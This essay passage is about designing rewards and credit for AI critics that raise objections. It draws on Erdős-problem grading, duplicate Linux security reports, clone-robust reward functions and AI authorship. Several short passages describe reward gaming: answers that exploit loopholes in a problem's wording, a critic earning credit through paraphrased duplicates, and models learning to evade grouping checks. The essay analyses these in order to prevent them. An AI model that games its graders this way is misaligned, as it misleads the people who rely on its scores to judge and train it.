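An objection can be true without being useful. If a plan gives the height of a wall as 80 metres on one page and 82 on another, a critic that points this out is right but may only have found a typing error.

The best evidence of how often this happens comes from mathematics. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran an AI research agent from Google DeepMind on the 700 problems that the site then listed as open. The agent's own checker passed 212 answers as possibly correct. Mathematicians found 12 of those too ambiguous to grade and sorted the other 200:

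| Grade | Answers |
|---|---|
| Wrong | 137 |
| Technically correct, but not an answer to what Erdős meant | 50 |
| Correct, and an answer to what he meant | 13 |

Most of the 50 relied on a mistake in the problem's wording or on an unintended meaning of a technical term, which often made the problem trivial. A computer-checked proof wouldn't have prevented this, because it would show only that the argument proves the statement as written. Somebody still has to know whether Erdős intended that statement.

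Under the engineer's scoring, these 200 answers would get 49.3 points (63 − 13.7) if every technically correct answer counted as right, and −5.7 points (13 − 18.7) if only the 13 did. Models have become much better at mathematics since then, but a developer who rewards technical correctness will still train them to look for loopholes.

The tests for matching old claims to a vindicated view are also useful here. The engineer should write down what the drilling found, then ask whether someone who acted on the objection would have looked in the right place, a test that the typing error fails.

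### Sharing credit among paraphrases

The engineer can credit each fault only once within a single critique. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (2026) uses a similar rule for AI agents that carry out long tasks, comparing the steps of a failed attempt with those of a reference attempt. A step earns credit only if it closely resembles a reference step that comes after all those already matched, so an agent can't earn more by repeating itself. Objections to a dam have no natural order, so the engineer would drop the ordering requirement but still credit each fault only once.

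Parallel critiques need a different rule. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, were trying to stop models from settling on one way of solving each problem. Their model writes eight solutions, and a larger model groups them by method. The training credit for each solution is:

Credit = (1 / fᵅ) × (score − average score) / standard deviation

Here f is the number of solutions in the group, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the formula favours rare methods. When α is 0, group size makes no difference.

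Suppose a critic writes eight critiques of the dam. Four correctly report the clay, one correctly reports a blocked drain, and three make the same wrong objection about earthquakes. With scores of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and α set to 1, the credit is:

| | Ignoring groups | Divided by group size |
|---|---|---|
| Each critique about the clay | 0.77 | 0.19 |
| The critique about the drain | 0.77 | 0.77 |
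| Each critique about earthquakes | −1.29 | −0.43 |

The formula now rewards the critic well for finding faults like the drain, which it would otherwise seldom mention. But it also reduces the penalty for a mistake that several critiques share. If the three wrong critiques had each made a different mistake, each would have received the full penalty of −1.29. The engineer should divide only the rewards and apply each penalty in full.

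Hu and colleagues measured how often at least one of several attempts was right, averaged over budgets of 1 to 64 attempts. On competition mathematics, one model scored 13.1% before training, 11.6% after ordinary training and 16.0% after training that favoured rare methods. Ordinary training lowered the score, probably because extra attempts help less when they all use the same approach. The advantage of favouring rare methods over no training shrank with more attempts, and on a set of very hard questions it had disappeared at 256 attempts. They also compared the model's correct solutions to 20 problems with published human ones. The new training brought out more of the human methods on four problems and made no difference on the other 16.

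An objection should earn credit for being rare only if it is right. Otherwise, a critic could earn credit for an unusual but false objection. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026) uses a similar condition when training a model to rewrite text in varied ways. It rewards each rewrite for the variety it adds, but counts only rewrites that still do the task.

Developers can also group answers to reward agreement. One of the two rewards in *Two is better than one* (2026) is the share of a model's attempts that reached the same answer. If seven critiques call the dam safe and an eighth finds the clay, each of the seven gets 7/8 and the eighth gets 1/8. This is gentler than giving the minority nothing, and it may work well when most attempts are right. But it would teach a critic to drop the kind of objection Ana made.

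Ben's agreement counted as evidence because he had found the seam independently. A's twelve paraphrases all come from one model with one set of training data, so their agreement adds little evidence. B's objection is better evidence if its developers built B separately from A, though models from different companies often share biases.

### Duplicate bug reports

The developers of the Linux operating system kernel have had this problem on a large scale. *Significant raise of reports*, by the kernel developer Willy Tarreau (wtarreau, 2026), describes the growth in reports to the kernel's private list for security flaws. About two years earlier, the list received two or three reports a week. Worthless AI-written reports raised this to about ten a week, and in early 2026 it reached between five and ten a day. By then most of the reports were correct, and the list had to bring in more people to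 handle them. It was also getting duplicates every day, which had never happened before.

In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable". According to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*, he blamed "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools." The headline describes the reports as junk, which fits badly with Tarreau's account. Large numbers of correct reports can evidently be a serious burden too.

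Relevance was also a problem. According to new kernel documentation quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, most bugs sent to the security team are ordinary bugs that people have wrongly classed as security flaws. These reports are correct but irrelevant, like many of the answers to Erdős's problems.

The new documentation requires people to report AI-found bugs publicly (Tom's Hardware, *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*). This should reduce duplicates, because people who report privately can't see that someone else has already reported the same bug. Public reporting also makes sense because secrecy protects very little if anyone with the same tool can find the bug.

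Torvalds also asked people to add to the AI's work by writing a patch. The engineer could do the same with her labels. A second objection about the clay would earn nothing for repeating the first, but it could earn credit for proposing where to drill or how to repair the foundation.

### When grouping hides a second fault

Any rule about duplicates depends on someone deciding which objections are the same. Hu and colleagues tell their grouping model to separate solutions only when the overall strategies are completely distinct, and to ignore differences in "sub-steps or implementation details". That rule seems reasonable for ways of solving an equation, but for the dam it would probably group Ana and Eli together, because both say there is weak clay under the works.

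Suppose twelve objections predict clay under the wall and a thirteenth predicts it under the spillway. The first borehole finds clay under the wall. Later the company drills under the spillway and finds a second seam. Only the thirteenth objection had identified it, but because it is grouped with the other twelve, it earns a thirteenth of a point. A critic trained this way would learn that mentioning the second seam brings little reward, and a company that read one objection from each group might repair the wall but not the spillway, which could then slide.

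Here the near miss was right about a different fault. If there is no second seam, a grader who labels the whole group at once could wrongly credit Eli with Ana's location. Hu and colleagues avoid this by grouping solutions and checking each one for correctness in separate steps. They acknowledge that their grouping model makes mistakes, particularly when approaches overlap.

A better rule for objections is that two are duplicates only if the same check would settle both and the same repair would fix both. One borehole can't settle both Ana's claim and Eli's, so they are separate. "The wall may slide" and "there is a weak layer in the foundation" look less alike, but they are duplicates if both refer to the clay under the wall.

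This rule is also harder to cheat. If the engineer grouped objections by wording, training would favour whichever paraphrases her grouping program failed to recognize, and the wording of A's twelve objections would soon vary even more. But applying the rule takes some knowledge of dams.

### How duplicates mislead a grader

Often no drilling result is available. Developers then show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and fit a formula that predicts their choices. They use this formula, called a reward function, to grade the model during training. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, showed that adding near-copies of an answer can change the grades even if nobody's opinion changes. They took the idea from voting theory, where the winner of a fair election shouldn't change just because a near-copy of one candidate also runs.

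The standard method ranks answers by their average win rate against all the answers in the data. Suppose people compare three objections to the dam. They prefer overflow to clay 65% of the time, clay to earthquakes 90% of the time, and overflow to earthquakes 55% of the time. Each objection is counted as winning 50% of the time against itself.

| Average win rate | Clay | Overflow | Earthquakes |
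|---|---|---|---|
| Three objections | 58.3% | 56.7% | 35.0% |
| With a paraphrase of the overflow objection | 52.5% | 55.0% | 37.5% |
| With the paraphrase, but the pair sharing one weight | 58.3% | 56.7% | 35.0% |

Adding the paraphrase moves overflow into first place, because clay now has one more opponent it usually loses to. When the paraphrase and the original share a single weight, clay is first again.

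Procaccia and colleagues calculate the weights by treating answers as points in a space where similar texts lie close together. An answer's weight is the share of that space closer to it than to any other answer in the data. A near-copy takes most of its weight from the original and little from anything else. They prove that, if people value similar answers similarly, adding a close enough copy barely changes the reward function.

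Procaccia and colleagues also tried this on descriptions of Paris. A language model wrote the descriptions and played three types of reader, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-copies changed the highest-graded topic from romance to art under the standard method, but hardly changed the grades when weights were used. Procaccia and colleagues point out that this test, which used one question and simulated readers, doesn't show how common the problem is. Their proof also assumes many comparisons of every pair of answers, while developers often have only one comparison per pair.

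These weights correct how the grader judges objections, but A would still collect a good grade twelve times. They would also be a terrible way to divide credit between an original and its copy. In one of Procaccia and colleagues' illustrations, adding a near-copy of an answer cuts the original's weight from 0.375 to 0.025 and gives the copy 0.395. The uneven split doesn't harm the grader, which gives the two almost the same grade anyway. But if the weights were shares of credit, someone who paraphrased Ana's memo could take 94% of the pair's credit.

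### Being right and being new

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", as Futurism's *Do the Math* reports, because the model had only found solutions that others had already published. Weil deleted the post. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, accused the model of passing off answers from the internet as its own. That seems unfair, since finding a forgotten solution is useful and the mistake was to call the problems unsolved.

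The site's "open" label was partly to blame. It means roughly that at least one mathematician searched online for a solution and failed to find one. Terence Tao has since set up a public list of AI contributions to the problems, sorted partly by whether earlier solutions exist.

But novelty is hard to establish in advance. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how Kevin Barreto, a student, announced on Christmas morning in 2025 that an AI model had solved Problem 333, which he believed no human had solved. Within hours, someone pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper.

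Feng and colleagues sorted their 13 good answers with this in mind:

| What the AI agent did | Problems | Closest human role |
|---|---|---|
| Found the first known solution | 2 | originator |
| Solved part of a problem first | 3 | originator of that part |
| Solved it, but an earlier solution existed | 3 | independent rediscoverer, perhaps |
| Found a published solution | 5 | popularizer |

They had once counted nine new solutions instead of five. Searching for earlier work and checking what each problem meant took longer than checking the proofs. One problem turned out to be answered by an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors apparently didn't realize they had solved it.

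The "perhaps" is there because independence is harder to establish for a model than for Ben. Feng and colleagues read the agent's logs to make sure it hadn't looked up the three rediscovered solutions. But the agent might have absorbed them during training without leaving a record, which they call "subconscious plagiarism". The company could ask Ben how he found the seam and check his notes. The equivalent test for a model would be to retrain it without the earlier solution, which is far too expensive to do routinely.

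Comparing dates is an easier test. Epoch AI (2026) built a set of 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026, and people or AI systems had solved 17 of them by late October. The training data of every model Epoch had tested ended by June, before any of these solutions appeared, so none of those models could have learned them in training. A model could still have learned an older solution that everyone has forgotten. *FrontierMath Erdős*, the paper about the problem set, notes that experts can need time to tell a significant new idea from repackaged work.

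AI systems now produce results that are right and new. Most mathematicians believed Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved it using tools from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. The disproof was a correct objection to the majority view, and within days related methods had settled other important questions.

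The engineer should therefore label separately whether an objection is right and whether it is new. Whether it is right depends on the dam, while whether it is new depends on what is already in the company's files, so the same objection could score 1 on Monday and 0 on Tuesday because Ana's memo turned up overnight. A critic that can't see the files can't learn from that difference, and might even learn not to report obvious faults because somebody has usually reported them already.

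So the label for being right is better for training. If the company wants new objections, it can give the critic a list of the existing ones and ask for objections that aren't on it. The company should use the label for being new to decide whether the critic has discovered anything, and expect to correct that label when someone finds an older memo with the same objection.

### Who signs the objection

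Acknowledging an AI system's objection is complicated because the system can find a fault but can't take responsibility for the objection. The Committee on Publication Ethics, whose position most academic publishers follow, says that AI tools can't be authors because they can't take responsibility for a paper. Feng and colleagues agree that people should always write mathematics papers, even when the AI's mathematics is entirely correct, because someone has to be responsible for mistakes and for crediting earlier work.

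This rule settles who is accountable, but not who had the idea. OpenAI's paper on the 1946 conjecture lists "OpenAI" as its only author. In Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow compares this to physics papers by teams of thousands, and thinks a published version should list everyone who worked on the model. He would treat a publicly released model as a tool, so someone who used it to solve a problem would disclose its role but not list its makers as authors. Mathematicians whose work went into the training data should be cited, like anyone else whose work a paper relies on.

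Fortnow also imagines a professor who writes a paper with a student by email, then discovers that the student was mostly passing the emails to ChatGPT and sending back its replies. The student shouldn't be an author, but Fortnow says it would feel strange for the professor to claim the paper alone. It would feel less strange if papers listed separately who found the ideas and who vouches for them. Wouter van Doorn, who works on Erdős problems in his spare time, told Quanta Magazine that many of his recent papers "should be mostly credited to AI". He deserves credit for simplifying and generalizing the AI's ideas so that other people can follow them.

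The dam company could do the same. If model B finds the seam and an engineer checks the evidence and signs the report, it should name both and explain what each did. The engineer deserves some of the credit that Chloe got, and the company will know whom to ask if the warning proves false.

### What a wrong objection costs

The penalty of 0.1 in the first example was arbitrary. At that level, an objection is worth making whenever the critic thinks it has more than a 1 in 11 chance of being right, so A could expect to do well by guessing.

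Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, give a more careful rule. They built OpenAI's automatic code reviewer, and they want it to raise the problems that score highest on:

(chance it is right × cost it would save) − cost of checking it − (chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm)

The deduction for checking applies to every objection, including right ones and duplicates. Suppose it is 0.1 in the dam case, and the other values stay the same. If paraphrases share a point, A gets 1 − 2.8 − 4 = −5.8 and B gets 1 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.1. Without the deduction, A would have got −1.8 whether it wrote 12 paraphrases or 120. With it, each extra paraphrase lowers A's score by 0.1, which is roughly in line with what the Linux developers' experience suggests.

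Trębacz and colleagues let their AI code reviewer miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. Programmers changed their code in response to about 53% of its comments. That is good evidence that the comments were useful, but the rate depends on persuasion as well as accuracy, since a correct comment that a programmer wrongly rejected would count as a failure. They also tested how many known bugs the reviewer found, but they acknowledge that this test can't show whether its new findings are right. Both measures are least reliable when the reviewer is right and everyone else is wrong.

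A strict rule about false alarms would also have kept Ana from objecting. With a checking cost of 0.1, an objection is worth raising only if its chance of being right is above about 18%. Neither Ana's memo nor Ben's report would have reached that level on its own, so the company would never have learned that they reached it together.

Trębacz and colleagues suggest a way round this. They argue that developers should not use the same system to grade a model in training and to review work for people. For training, they prefer automatic checks that catch as many mistakes as possible, even if they raise too many false alarms. The engineer could likewise train her critic to report every fault it suspects, with a probability for each, and grade those probabilities with a scoring rule. A separate program could then merge the duplicates, combine the evidence from independently built models, and show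 people only the objections worth checking.
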